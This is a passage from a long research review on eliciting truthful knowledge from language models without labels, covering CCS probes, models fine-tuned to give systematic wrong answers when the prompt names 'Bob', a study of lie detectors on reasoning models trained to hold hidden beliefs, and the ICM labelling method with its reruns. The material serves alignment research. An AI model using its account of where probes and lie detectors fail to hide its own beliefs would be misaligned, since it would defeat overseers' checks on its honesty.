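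Labels did not solve the problem in their experiments. They trained probes on labeled true and false statements, using a method by Azaria and Mitchell, and tested them on a topic left out of training. Accuracy was 81 to 83% on scientific facts but 37 to 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions of those facts. After they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53 to 60%. Their explanation is that people can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and many properties coincide with truth in such statements, including "appears in textbooks" and "socially acceptable to assert".

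Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The investor can forecast well by reversing the tips, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle doesn't act on them. This distinction matters much more for detecting lies than for producing training labels, which only need to be correct.

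### Normalising within clusters

If a distracting word survives because its effects average out over the whole dataset, subtracting the average separately for each word should remove it. In the banana group of the table above, the "positive" halves average +1 and the "negative" halves −1, so subtracting these averages leaves zero. Laurito and colleagues do this without knowing the distraction in advance. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which cancels most of what differs between them, including truth. They then use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by what is left, such as the added word, and normalise each group separately before training an ordinary probe.

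They tested the method on Mistral-7B with the film reviews. The table gives average accuracy on sentiment, measured on held-out reviews that they normalised in the usual way:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Within clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
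| Stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method recovers much of the lost accuracy, except for the principal component with Alice's opinion. It also usually helped on five other models, but it reduced accuracy on Phi-2 in the stated-opinion experiment. It did not change the effect of prompt wording, where there is no distraction to remove. It should also fail when most questions in a cluster have the same answer, for the same reason that unbalanced labels hurt ordinary CCS.

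The implied-opinion experiment came out differently. On Mistral-7B, none of the CCS probes adopted Alice's wrong answers about companies, even with the usual normalisation, and the principal component got every company text right. The model's own accuracy on those texts fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her dislike of capitalism. CCS was meant to find the correct answers even when the model's own answers are wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference, because a model with 7 billion parameters may represent Alice's bias less clearly than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve. They don't claim to have solved it, and say that their method can't tell a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

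### Models trained to err for Bob

A prompt about Alice only suggests a point of view, but Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make errors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the correct one with its first digit raised by one.

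In the main test, the team trained probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter, and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. They report how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe each method recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

A probe trained on Bob's answers gives the floor, 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts gives the ceiling, 0.87.

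| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All, from Alice and Bob | 15% |
| Principal component | All, from Alice and Bob | 36% |

This partly answers Farquhar and colleagues. The correct answer remained in the activations when the model was giving Bob's answer, and CCS probes trained on Alice's prompts rarely switched to Bob's answers. Probes trained with labels switched to them more often, particularly in the later layers. The two unsupervised methods therefore seem more likely to find features that don't depend on who is speaking.

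The last two rows weaken this answer considerably. CCS lost most of its advantage over the floor when it trained on every question, including the hard ones and the ones that produce false answers. A method that needs no labels should be able to use all of these questions. CCS worked reasonably well only on questions already chosen because the model answers them truthfully, and choosing them takes much the same knowledge as labelling them. It also did worse when the phrasing varied. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with one prompt template and none of it with a mixture of templates.

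Bob's errors are also an easy case, since the name in the prompt signals them and the same model has learned to be truthful for Alice. Mallen and colleagues note that a model might instead always rely on a process that matches the truth only on questions people can check. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested something closer to this, using 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that showed in their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.82, partly because the tests favoured beliefs that were legible there.

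### What would have to favour truth

Stricter consistency rules could eliminate the cruder rivals to truth. For instance, nothing would make a probe that tracks the word "Banana" treat "A and B" correctly. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would eliminate people's opinions, because a coherent person's beliefs obey the same logic as the truth. Representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Burns responded to this kind of worry by arguing that there would be only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many features for that to work.

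Some criterion other than consistency would then have to single out truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy as a criterion alongside coherence, and Mallen and colleagues suggest that truth should agree with people's confident judgments, help the model make predictions and stay the same under paraphrase. But a feature for "what a well-informed person would say" meets all of these conditions too. It matches truth on every question that people can reliably label, and differs only where the experts are wrong or have no answer.

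The remaining possibility is that pretraining itself favours truth. Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered a similar hypothesis, that a model keeps one central representation of the truth, or of a typical speaker's beliefs, and adjusts its output to suit the context. Their results fit this hypothesis, though half of the fine-tuning had also rewarded truthful answers. The results cannot show which of the two the model represents on questions that nobody can answer, because scoring a probe requires known answers.

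## Scoring a set of labels: mutual predictability and logical consistency

CCS compares the two answers to a single question. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) instead rates a label by how well the model can predict it from the labels on all the other examples. Wen and colleagues combine this measure with a count of logical contradictions to score a whole set of labels, and ICM searches for the set with the highest score.

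### The two terms

Every task becomes a list of claims to mark "True" or "False". In GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, a claim is a worked solution, such as one concluding that each of Arnel's boxes holds 5 pencils, and the text ends with "I think this Claim is". To score one label, ICM puts all the other labelled claims into the prompt, adds the claim in question without its label, and records the probability that the base model gives to that label as the next word. Doing this for every claim and adding the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the set:

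$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ a claim, $y_i$ its label, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ everything except that one example. The sum is zero if the model gives every label a probability of 1, and falls as the labels become harder to predict. A single label that doesn't fit can lower the sum a lot, since a label with a probability of 0.01 lowers it about as much as 44 labels with a probability of 0.9. Mutual predictability is closely related to the joint probability of the whole set, for which the model predicts each label only from the ones before it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the two nearly agree for large sets of weakly dependent examples.

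The second term covers logical consistency:

$$I(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j),$$

where $c$ is either 0 or 1 for each pair of labelled claims. Wen and colleagues describe $c$ as a check on whether two labels are consistent with each other, which suggests that it equals 1 when they are. Read that way, $I(D)$ would count the consistent pairs, and subtracting it would penalise a set for being consistent. Their repair step, however, runs only when $I(D)$ is not zero, and it begins by picking a contradictory pair. The reading that makes sense is therefore that $c$ equals 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because $i$ and $j$ both run over the whole set, each contradictory pair counts twice.

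The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictability weighs against contradictions. Wen and colleagues always start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

### A useless labelling can win

The four statements about harmlessness, two sensible ones and their reversed versions, show how the terms trade off. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity each row uses the same probability for all four labels. The all-"True" row has the highest probability because a model given three "True" labels will assign a high probability to a fourth.

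| Labelling | Probability of each label (invented) | $P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ at $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: honesty and correct code | 0.95 → 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Everything "True" | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |
| Inverted: lying and hacked tests | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |

The arrow in the sensible row marks the drop from 0.95, the figure for identical labels, to the 0.90 used in its score. The inverted labelling scores far lower, as it should, but the useless labelling scores highest. A contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, and at $\alpha = 50$ a single label makes up for that if its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.94. With these numbers, the sensible labelling scores highest only when $\alpha$ is below about 18.5, which is lower than any value Wen and colleagues report using. A larger dataset of mirrored statements wouldn't help, because both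 terms grow in proportion to its size.

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They report that maximising $U(D)$ alone left many contradictions among the labels, so their procedure also repairs contradictory pairs directly. Once it has repaired them all, $I(D)$ is zero and mutual predictability alone ranks the remaining candidates. The value of $\alpha$ then affects only how strictly the search accepts new labels, and they lower it when the search rejects too many.

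The result also depends on whether $P(D)$ is a sum, as Wen and colleagues print it in both the paper and the shorter post, or an average. With an average, the three scores become −5.3, −6.6 and −25.5, and the sensible labelling scores highest. Over thousands of examples, however, the count of contradictions would then outweigh any gain in predictability. A sum is also a poor way to compare sets of different sizes. The empty set scores zero, the maximum, and adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points unless the new example makes the other labels easier to guess. This matters because ICM builds its set one label at a time, so anyone rebuilding it from the formula has to choose between a sum and an average.

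### What counts as a contradiction

Alpaca, the set of paired chatbot replies, has the simplest rule. Each pair of replies yields two claims, "A is more helpful and harmless than B" and the reverse, and exactly one of them must be true. The same rule applies when the model judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The rule's main effect is to force exactly half of the labels to be "True", so the claims cannot all get the same label.

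For the maths problems, Wen and colleagues state the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that, when a problem has several proposed solutions, at most one numerical answer can be right, and solutions that reach the same number must get the same label. These constraints still allow every solution to be labelled false. ICM's maths labels evidently avoided this, since a model trained on them reached 77% accuracy, but the logical consistency term can't be the reason.

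Wen and colleagues give the same rule for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule Wen's group actually applied was based on the answer key. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. The rule doesn't reveal which group of answers is true, but if the model is confident about any one answer, the rule determines the labels of the others.

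Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the leak with a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule gives them the same label, and the model only has to identify London as a capital to reject all four. The four answers also contradict one another, so the model would give a low probability to all of them being "True", which would lower the mutual predictability of those labels. Wen and colleagues had worried about training on the golden labels by accident, and reran the method on a copy of the data without them. That check would have missed this leak if the copy still contained the identifiers that group the answers.

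### Why "True" ends up on the right side

Consistency rules alone can't distinguish the sensible labelling from the inverted one, just as the CCS loss can't distinguish the two ends of its direction. In ICM, the wording favours the sensible labelling. The word "harmless" helps, and so do the label words, because "true" follows correct claims far more often than incorrect ones in pretraining data. The 0.6 in the table is an invented value representing how this wording counts against an inverted labelling.

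In one fairly direct test of the anchor, Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from a few labels that were all wrong. If the labels only had to agree with one another, the search could have extended the inverted pattern to the whole dataset, pushing accuracy far below chance, but accuracy dropped only moderately. In a comment on their forum post, a reader replicating the work also credited these "semantic anchors", such as the words "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", with a large part of the result.

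The anchor is probably weaker when the prompt contains many examples. A model given 150 claims with inverted labels may infer that "True" means "wrong" here, which would make the inverted labelling nearly as predictable as the sensible one. The maths rule gives some extra protection, because an inverted labelling marks two different wrong answers to the same problem "True", which is a contradiction. Alpaca's mirror rule gives none, because swapping every label leaves each pair as consistent as before.

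### Removing the logical rules

Wen and colleagues ran the method without logical consistency. On TruthfulQA the results were only moderately worse, because the search rarely gave every claim the same label. On Alpaca the search almost always did so, and the method failed. They also report that removing logical consistency often leaves the best runs as good as before but makes results vary more between runs.

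The difference is probably due to how well the model has learned each concept. On TruthfulQA, models trained on golden labels reach 92% accuracy, so a truthful labelling is also fairly predictable, and giving every claim the same label gains little. Helpfulness is much harder to judge. Training on ICM's own labels gave 68% accuracy on Alpaca, where sensible labels are presumably hard to predict even from many examples. If each had a probability of 0.65, another made-up number, it would contribute −0.43 to the sum, compared with −0.05 for a label in an all-"True" set. A better search would not fix this, because the useless labelling has the higher mutual predictability.

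The TruthfulQA result also limits how much the leak could have raised accuracy. Removing the rule removes the answer key's influence too, so the moderate loss includes both the rule's legitimate benefit and the effect of the leaked information. Most of the accuracy on TruthfulQA must have had other sources.

Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the more important term, and suggest that it also enforces finer kinds of consistency than any simple rule could express. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) offers some support for this. It uses ICM to predict the opinions of different groups, and describes ICM's score as mutual predictability alone. When models were asked separately about a survey question's two mutually exclusive options, those prompted with ICM's labels gave logically compatible answers more often than those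 prompted with golden labels. On Alpaca, though, mutual predictability led to an easy but wrong labeling unless a rule excluded it.

Even with the rules, the method can fail on Alpaca. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with the original hyperparameters, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. They report that other researchers had similar problems. If the mirror rule was working, the labels can't all have been the same, so labels can apparently be free of contradictions and still be no better than chance.

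### How the score differs from CCS and from low entropy

The two terms of the ICM score roughly match the two terms of the CCS loss. $I(D)$ penalises contradictions, as the consistency term does, and $P(D)$ is high only when the model is confident, which the confidence term also rewards. However, a CCS probe can be confident about each question separately, as long as one direction in the activations works for all of them, whereas in ICM the model's confidence in a label has to come from the other labels.

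Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss. Mutual predictability excludes obscure wrong features but may not exclude prominent ones. If the labels depended on whether a question had an even number of letters, a language model would be unlikely to detect the pattern in its prompt, so $P(D)$ would be low. But if each prompt contained Alice's verdict, a model could easily infer that "True" means "Alice agrees", and her verdicts on two mirrored claims would obey the mirror rule just as truth does. Only the ordinary meaning of the word "True" would count against such a labelling.

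In the direct comparison, ICM did much better than CCS:

| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The comparison favours CCS in one respect, because Wen and colleagues report its best result across all layers and both possible directions. But on TruthfulQA it favours ICM, which, unlike the CCS probe, used a rule derived from the answer key.

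These figures don't show that mutual predictability is itself the better principle. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe based on the same idea, which looks for consistent labels such that a probe trained on some of them predicts the rest well. On several truth datasets it did about as well as CCS, and both often came close to a supervised probe. They argue that predicting held-out labels from activations amounts to looking for a wide gap between two groups, which CCS's confidence term also does. ICM's advantage on the three benchmarks may therefore come less from mutual predictability than from making the predictions with a whole language model that is given the task in words.

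Other researchers have tried to elicit abilities without labels by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions. For a claim that the model considers true with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H = -p \log p - (1 - p)\log(1 - p).$$

Entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as the model becomes certain either way. Predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 both have an entropy of about 0.2. Suppose a model, considering each statement alone, gives a probability of 0.95 both to the statement that honesty is more harmless than lying and to the statement that hacked tests are more harmless than correct code. Both predictions have low entropy, and minimising it further would only make the model more certain of each. Under ICM, the label on honesty, together with others like it, would make the label on hacked tests harder to predict, so the search would be more likely to change the label on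 hacked tests.

Both objectives are vulnerable to the same shortcut, since a model that is certain every claim is true has zero entropy and perfect mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues note that the work on entropy has focused on maths and coding with particular Alibaba Qwen models, while they also tested vaguer concepts such as helpfulness. Their experiments compare ICM with CCS but not with entropy minimisation.

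## Searching for the best-scoring labels, and what the search costs

The ICM score can compare any two sets of labels, but there are far too many possible sets to compare them all. Four statements can be labelled in sixteen ways, while 256 claims can be labelled in about $10^{77}$ ways, or about $10^{38}$ if the claims come in mirrored pairs with one "True" in each. Wen and colleagues therefore use an approximate search modelled on simulated annealing, which makes many small changes to a solution and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, though less often as the run goes on. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a poor set of labels that no single change improves.

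### One round of the search

The search picks eight claims, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions among them. It then deals with one claim per round.

Each round starts by drawing a claim at random. The claim may already have a label, so the search can revisit earlier decisions. Unlabelled claims that share a logical rule with a labelled one get a higher weight in the draw, for example 100 times the usual weight. At that weight, if a batch of 256 Alpaca claims has eight labelled claims whose mirror images are all unlabelled, about three draws in four will land on a mirror image.

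The base model reads all the other labelled claims, followed by the drawn one, and the claim gets whichever label the model finds more likely. The search repairs any contradictions this causes and recalculates the score of the whole set. If the score has risen, the change stays. If it has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, the change stays with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature:

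$$T = \max\!\left(T_{\min},\; \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \log n}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the round number, $T_0 = 10$, $T_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$. With the natural logarithm, $T$ in round 100 is $10/(1 + 0.99 \times 4.6)$, or about 1.8. A change that lowers the score by 2 points then stays with probability $e^{-2/1.8}$, or about one in three.

| Round | Temperature | Chance of keeping a 2-point drop |
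|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 82% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 13% |

The temperature falls so slowly that it would take about $e^{1009}$ rounds to reach its floor of 0.01. The search therefore keeps accepting some harmful changes for as long as it runs.

A 2-point drop in the score is small, because the score multiplies mutual predictability by $\alpha$, which is usually 50. A single label whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.865 lowers the score by 2 points. A new label with a probability of 0.9 can lower it by 5.3 points, and in round 100 the search would then keep that label only 5% of the time. At $\alpha = 20$ the drop would be 2.1 points and the search would keep the label 31% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore speeds up the search, though Wen and colleagues found that a large value usually gives better labels. They chose the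 value by watching how fast the search ran, without validation data.

Their measured speeds are closer to the lenient case. Labelling 128 claims took an average of 2.0 rounds per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K. A 5% acceptance rate would mean about twenty. They may have lowered $\alpha$ for these runs, or a new label may usually make the existing ones easier to predict, or their code may average the log-probabilities instead of summing them. The printed pseudocode also has a mistake, because it uses $N$ for both the number of claims and the number of rounds. At the measured speeds, a loop that followed it literally would stop after 128 rounds, with between a quarter and a half of the claims labelled.

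### Repairing contradictions

The repair step picks a contradictory pair, lists the label combinations the rules allow for it, and chooses the one that gives the whole set the highest score. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times. Two mirrored Alpaca claims have two allowed combinations, while two maths solutions with different answers have three, because both solutions may be false.

The search repairs contradictions before it decides whether to accept or reject a new label. Suppose it has wrongly labeled two solutions "True" that both put 4 pencils in each of Arnel's boxes, and it now draws a solution that correctly says 5. The model labels this solution "True", which contradicts both earlier labels. If the search scored the set at this point, it would probably reject the correct label because of the earlier mistakes. The repair step instead tries alternative labels and may change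 the two earlier ones to "False", which would remove the contradiction.

Wen and colleagues appear to keep a repair only if it raises the score. If so, contradictory labels can survive when they are predictable enough. In the invented example of the four harmlessness statements, the all-"True" labelling scored higher than the sensible one, so under this rule the search would have rejected a repair that changed the first to the second.

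### Why eight random labels

The search starts with eight labels as a compromise between labeling no claims and labeling all of them. With no starting labels, the model has no examples from which to infer the task, and the labels it assigns are barely better than chance. In preliminary tests, starting with a label on every claim often trapped the search in a poor solution, whether the labels were random or the model's own zero-shot guesses.

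A random start is often bad. If each of the eight labels has an even chance of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is 1 in 256, and the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7. In the TruthfulQA test where an all-wrong start reduced accuracy only moderately, random starts led to about the same average accuracy as golden labels, with slightly more variation between runs. Wen and colleagues attribute this similar accuracy to the repeated revision of labels, which lets the search correct early mistakes.

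This result may not carry over to Alpaca, where correcting one label also fixes only the label for the same two responses in reverse order. On TruthfulQA, the leaked answer key lets one confident judgment correct every label on a question.

### What a run costs

Changing one label changes the prompt for every other claim, so each round has to recalculate the probability of every label in the set. Shrivastava and colleagues calculated how many forward passes the search takes, where one pass runs one prompt through the model. If the final set has $n$ labels, each label takes at least about $n/2$ passes on average, and the whole run takes at least $n^2/2$. Doubling the number of labels quadruples that minimum.

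For 256 claims, this lower bound is about 33,000 passes. At the two rounds per label measured on Alpaca, it becomes about 66,000, plus extra scoring for repairs. The passes also get longer as labels are added, because each prompt contains nearly all the other labelled claims. Unless the code reuses work on the parts that prompts share, the amount of text processed grows with the cube of the number of labels. Wen and colleagues report computation only as rounds per label, which doesn't reflect this growth because a late round needs hundreds of passes and an early one only about ten.

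Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. A simpler method, bootstrapping, labelled 1,000 claims from the same dataset in about 40 minutes.

They describe the 256 claims as a complete batch, which suggests that the official code splits larger datasets into batches. If it labels each batch separately, the 2,048 Alpaca training examples would need roughly half a million passes instead of four million. The labels in one batch would then not have to be predictable from those in another.

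*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proposes Gibbs sampling, which takes less computation than ICM's search. Each step picks one question, draws a new answer according to the model's probabilities given all the other current answers, and keeps it. Because the search doesn't rescore the whole set, each step takes one prediction instead of one for every label. The paper also applies this method to open-ended answers, whereas the computation needed for mutual predictability limits ICM to tasks with a few possible answers, such as "True" and "False".

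The theory guarantees that Gibbs sampling will eventually favour coherent sets of answers, but not within a reasonable time. Lowering the temperature makes the sampler favour coherent sets more strongly, but it can also trap the sampler in a narrow region before it has explored enough. The team saw this in their experiments, so they keep the temperature moderate and stop early.

### A version for long inputs

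The original search has to fit the labelled claims into one prompt, so it doesn't work with long inputs, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged in their shorter post. A single example from the training data of a commercial assistant can take up thousands of tokens. The search also labels one claim at a time, so little of it can run in parallel. For their experiments on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the team replaced both the long prompt and the annealing.

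The new version first has the base model label every example with no other examples in the prompt. It then divides the data at random into groups called folds. For each fold, the team fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. They then merge the new labels, train the model on them, and repeat the process from a new random division.

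Measuring mutual predictability exactly by fine-tuning would require a separate model for every example, or 5,000 models for 5,000 preference pairs. With ten folds, ten models are enough, and they can train at the same time. Wen and colleagues give the number of training runs as the dataset size divided by $F$, their symbol for the number of folds, but this is correct only if $F$ is the size of a fold.

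Examples linked by a logical rule always go into the same fold. Otherwise a model could train on "reply A is better than reply B" with the label "True" and then label "reply B is better than reply A" by reversing it. The second label would be highly predictable, but only because of the logical rule.

The repair step is simpler too. In each group of linked examples, this version finds the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. If the model gives a 0.7 probability that "A is better than B" is true and a 0.9 probability that "B is better than A" is true, the second claim stays "True" and the first becomes "False". The pseudocode picks labels that maximise $c$, the consistency check, so $c$ has to equal 1 here when labels agree, which is the reverse of its meaning in the ICM score.

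For maths solutions, this repair can leave gaps. If the model is most confident that one particular solution is false, the rules don't determine how to label solutions with other answers. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid this in their own methods by starting from the solution most likely to be true. If the model considers it more likely true than false, they mark it and every solution with the same answer "True" and the rest "False". If not, they mark every solution to that problem "False".

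The fold-based version differs from the original in more than scale, because it has no temperature, no overall score and no decision to accept or reject. It also starts from zero-shot guesses on every example, which often left the original search stuck. It may get stuck less often because it relabels a whole fold at once instead of testing one change at a time.

The methods also differ after the first cycle, because the pseudocode starts each new set of copies from a model already trained on the merged labels of every fold. Each copy has therefore already learned from the labels it is supposed to predict without seeing them. This probably makes old labels more likely to survive, whether or not the rest of the data supports them. Because of these differences, the results on Claude aren't evidence that the annealing search works, or vice versa.

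### Reruns and replications

When Shrivastava and colleagues reran the official code, label accuracy on Alpaca fell from about 75% to about 46%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those behind their published results. On the task of judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, label accuracy in the rerun reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues had reported about 80% test accuracy on this task using ICM's labels, and about 65% for the base model with no examples. The rerun's best labels were therefore about as accurate as the base model's guesses without examples.

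The size of the drop in accuracy on Alpaca suggests that the search replaced correct labels. If the peak came halfway through, 96 of the first 128 labels were right. A final accuracy of 46% means about 118 of the 256 labels were correct, which leaves only 22 among the last 128 unless some earlier labels changed. Only a very early peak could explain the drop without such changes. Revising labels helps the search recover from a bad start, but it can evidently also undo a good one. Completely reversing "better" and "worse" would have turned 75% accuracy into 25%, so the final labels probably followed some pattern with little connection to helpfulness.

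The cause could be the search or the score. If the bad labels scored lower than the good ones, a better search would fix the problem, for instance by returning to the highest-scoring set it had found. If they scored higher, a better search would reach them sooner. Shrivastava and colleagues plotted accuracy, not the score, so their results don't show which is the case. Mahbub and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the highest-scoring labels, which protects against an unlucky search but would make bad labels more likely if they score higher.

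Nobody can see the peak in label accuracy without correct labels to compare against, and ICM is meant for tasks that lack them. This makes it hard to stop the search at its peak, the way developers often stop a training run when accuracy on labelled validation examples begins to fall. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore considered it unfair to report the accuracy at the peak, especially since the search spent little time near it. Fifty trusted labels would be enough to notice a fall from 75% to 46%, since the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. But on a task that people can't judge, those fifty labels would be as hard to get as any others.

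The rerun also showed that the original prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually treat the space before a word as part of the word, so text that ends in a space is rare in pretraining except before numbers. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly in the zero-shot setting and more with randomly labelled examples. The published ICM results may therefore be lower than the method could achieve. The space doesn't explain why the rerun failed, since the published results came from prompts that also had it.

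The original team appears not to have publicly explained the failed rerun. They revised their paper in January 2026, the same month Shrivastava and colleagues published the rerun, but the revision doesn't mention it. In forum comments, the paper's first author, Wen, has defended the potential of unsupervised elicitation for tasks beyond human ability but has not discussed the rerun. Fabien Roger is an author of both the ICM paper and the rerun, so the two groups are not rivals.

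Other evidence is more favourable. Wen and colleagues were initially sceptical of their own results, and one co-author reproduced them on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku with separately written code. Mahbub and colleagues got useful labels from the search on four datasets, though with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, predictions made using the labels were worse than zero-shot prompting on three of the four. Shi Feng is an author of both that study and the ICM paper. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, shares no authors with the ICM paper and applies ICM to three sets of moral judgments. None of these studies repeats the Alpaca or blog-post experiments on Llama, so the rerun remains the only outside check on those figures.

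Two programmers published their own implementations of ICM within days of the paper's release. ericflo (2025), in *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) Implementation*, kept the original settings and used no consistency rule for TruthfulQA, which avoids the leak from the answer key. codelion (2025), in *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, chose 20 starting labels, $T_0 = 3$ and $\alpha = 100$. If the temperature follows the same formula, these settings make the search far stricter. In round 100, if Wen and colleagues' settings would accept a given drop in predictability one time in three, codelion's would accept it less than one time in a thousand. codelion's example commands also use a small model already trained as an assistant, whereas ICM was designed for base models.

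Neither programmer's documentation reports how accurate the resulting labels are. A community article about codelion's code, *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), claims that combining ICM with direct preference optimization (training a model on preference pairs without a reward model) outperforms methods that use human supervision. The article has not been peer reviewed, and it does not test whether the original results can be reproduced.

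## How the labels compare with human labels

ICM came within about a point of golden labels, and matching those is about the best that elicitation can do on a benchmark. It did slightly better than crowd labels, which often come from one annotator per example and contain many mistakes. It had mixed results against Anthropic's production labels, the preference judgments that the company pays for to train its commercial assistants. Nearly all of these figures come from the team that invented the method, and an outside rerun failed on two of the four benchmark tasks.

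### Four tasks with reference answers

For three of the tasks, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on ICM's labels and then tested it on new claims. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the labels that came with the benchmark.

| Task | Llama model | Training claims | Test claims | Source of the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion parameters | 2,560 | 2,971 | Checks of the final answer and the steps |
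| TruthfulQA | 70 billion | 2,560 | 1,000 | The benchmark's answer key |
| Alpaca | 70 billion | 2,048 | 933 | Majority vote of four people |

On the fourth task, judging a blogger's gender, the labels went into the prompt as solved examples. The January 2026 revision of the paper added two more comparisons, one with labels from GPT-4o and one with a CCS probe. The figures are test accuracies.

| Task | Base model, no labels | Benchmark's labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
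|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 78.1% (golden) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% (golden) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% (one person per pair) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 65% | 80.5% (golden) | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, training on ICM's labels produced about 96% of the improvement over the base model that training on golden labels did. The remaining gap was 1.1 points on each dataset, or 33 of the 2,971 GSM8K claims and 11 of the 1,000 TruthfulQA claims. Accuracy varied by 0.5 to 1 point between training runs, so it is fair to call the results a match.

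The match holds for small training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that scores from training on golden labels rose about ten points when they used all the available training data, but they did not test ICM at that size. The consistency rule also leaked information from the answer key, which raised the TruthfulQA figure somewhat.

ICM's performance also varied with model size. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about equally well with the 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues expected an elicitation method to improve with the base model, but this result covers only one dataset and two model sizes. In one comparison in the January revision, the larger model is the one that does better with human labels.

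### One person's judgment against a vote of four

Alpaca is the only benchmark where ICM could beat the human labels, because its human training labels are flawed. Each one comes from a single annotator and reflects that person's mistakes and personal preferences. The test answers are decided by a vote of four annotators, which removes some of these flaws.

ICM's 2.5-point advantage comes to about 23 of the 933 test items. On a test set this size, chance alone can shift one model's measured accuracy by about three points in either direction. Both models were tested on the same items, which cancels some of that noise but probably not all. So the claim that ICM "outperforms crowdsourced labels" is probably true, but the advantage is small.

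The labels were also still judged against human choices. ICM's labels were better than one annotator's at predicting what four annotators would choose, which suggests that they contain less noise but doesn't suggest judgment beyond what people have. Nobody trained a model on four-person votes for comparison, so it is unknown how much higher than 68% a model could have scored.

### Labels from a stronger model

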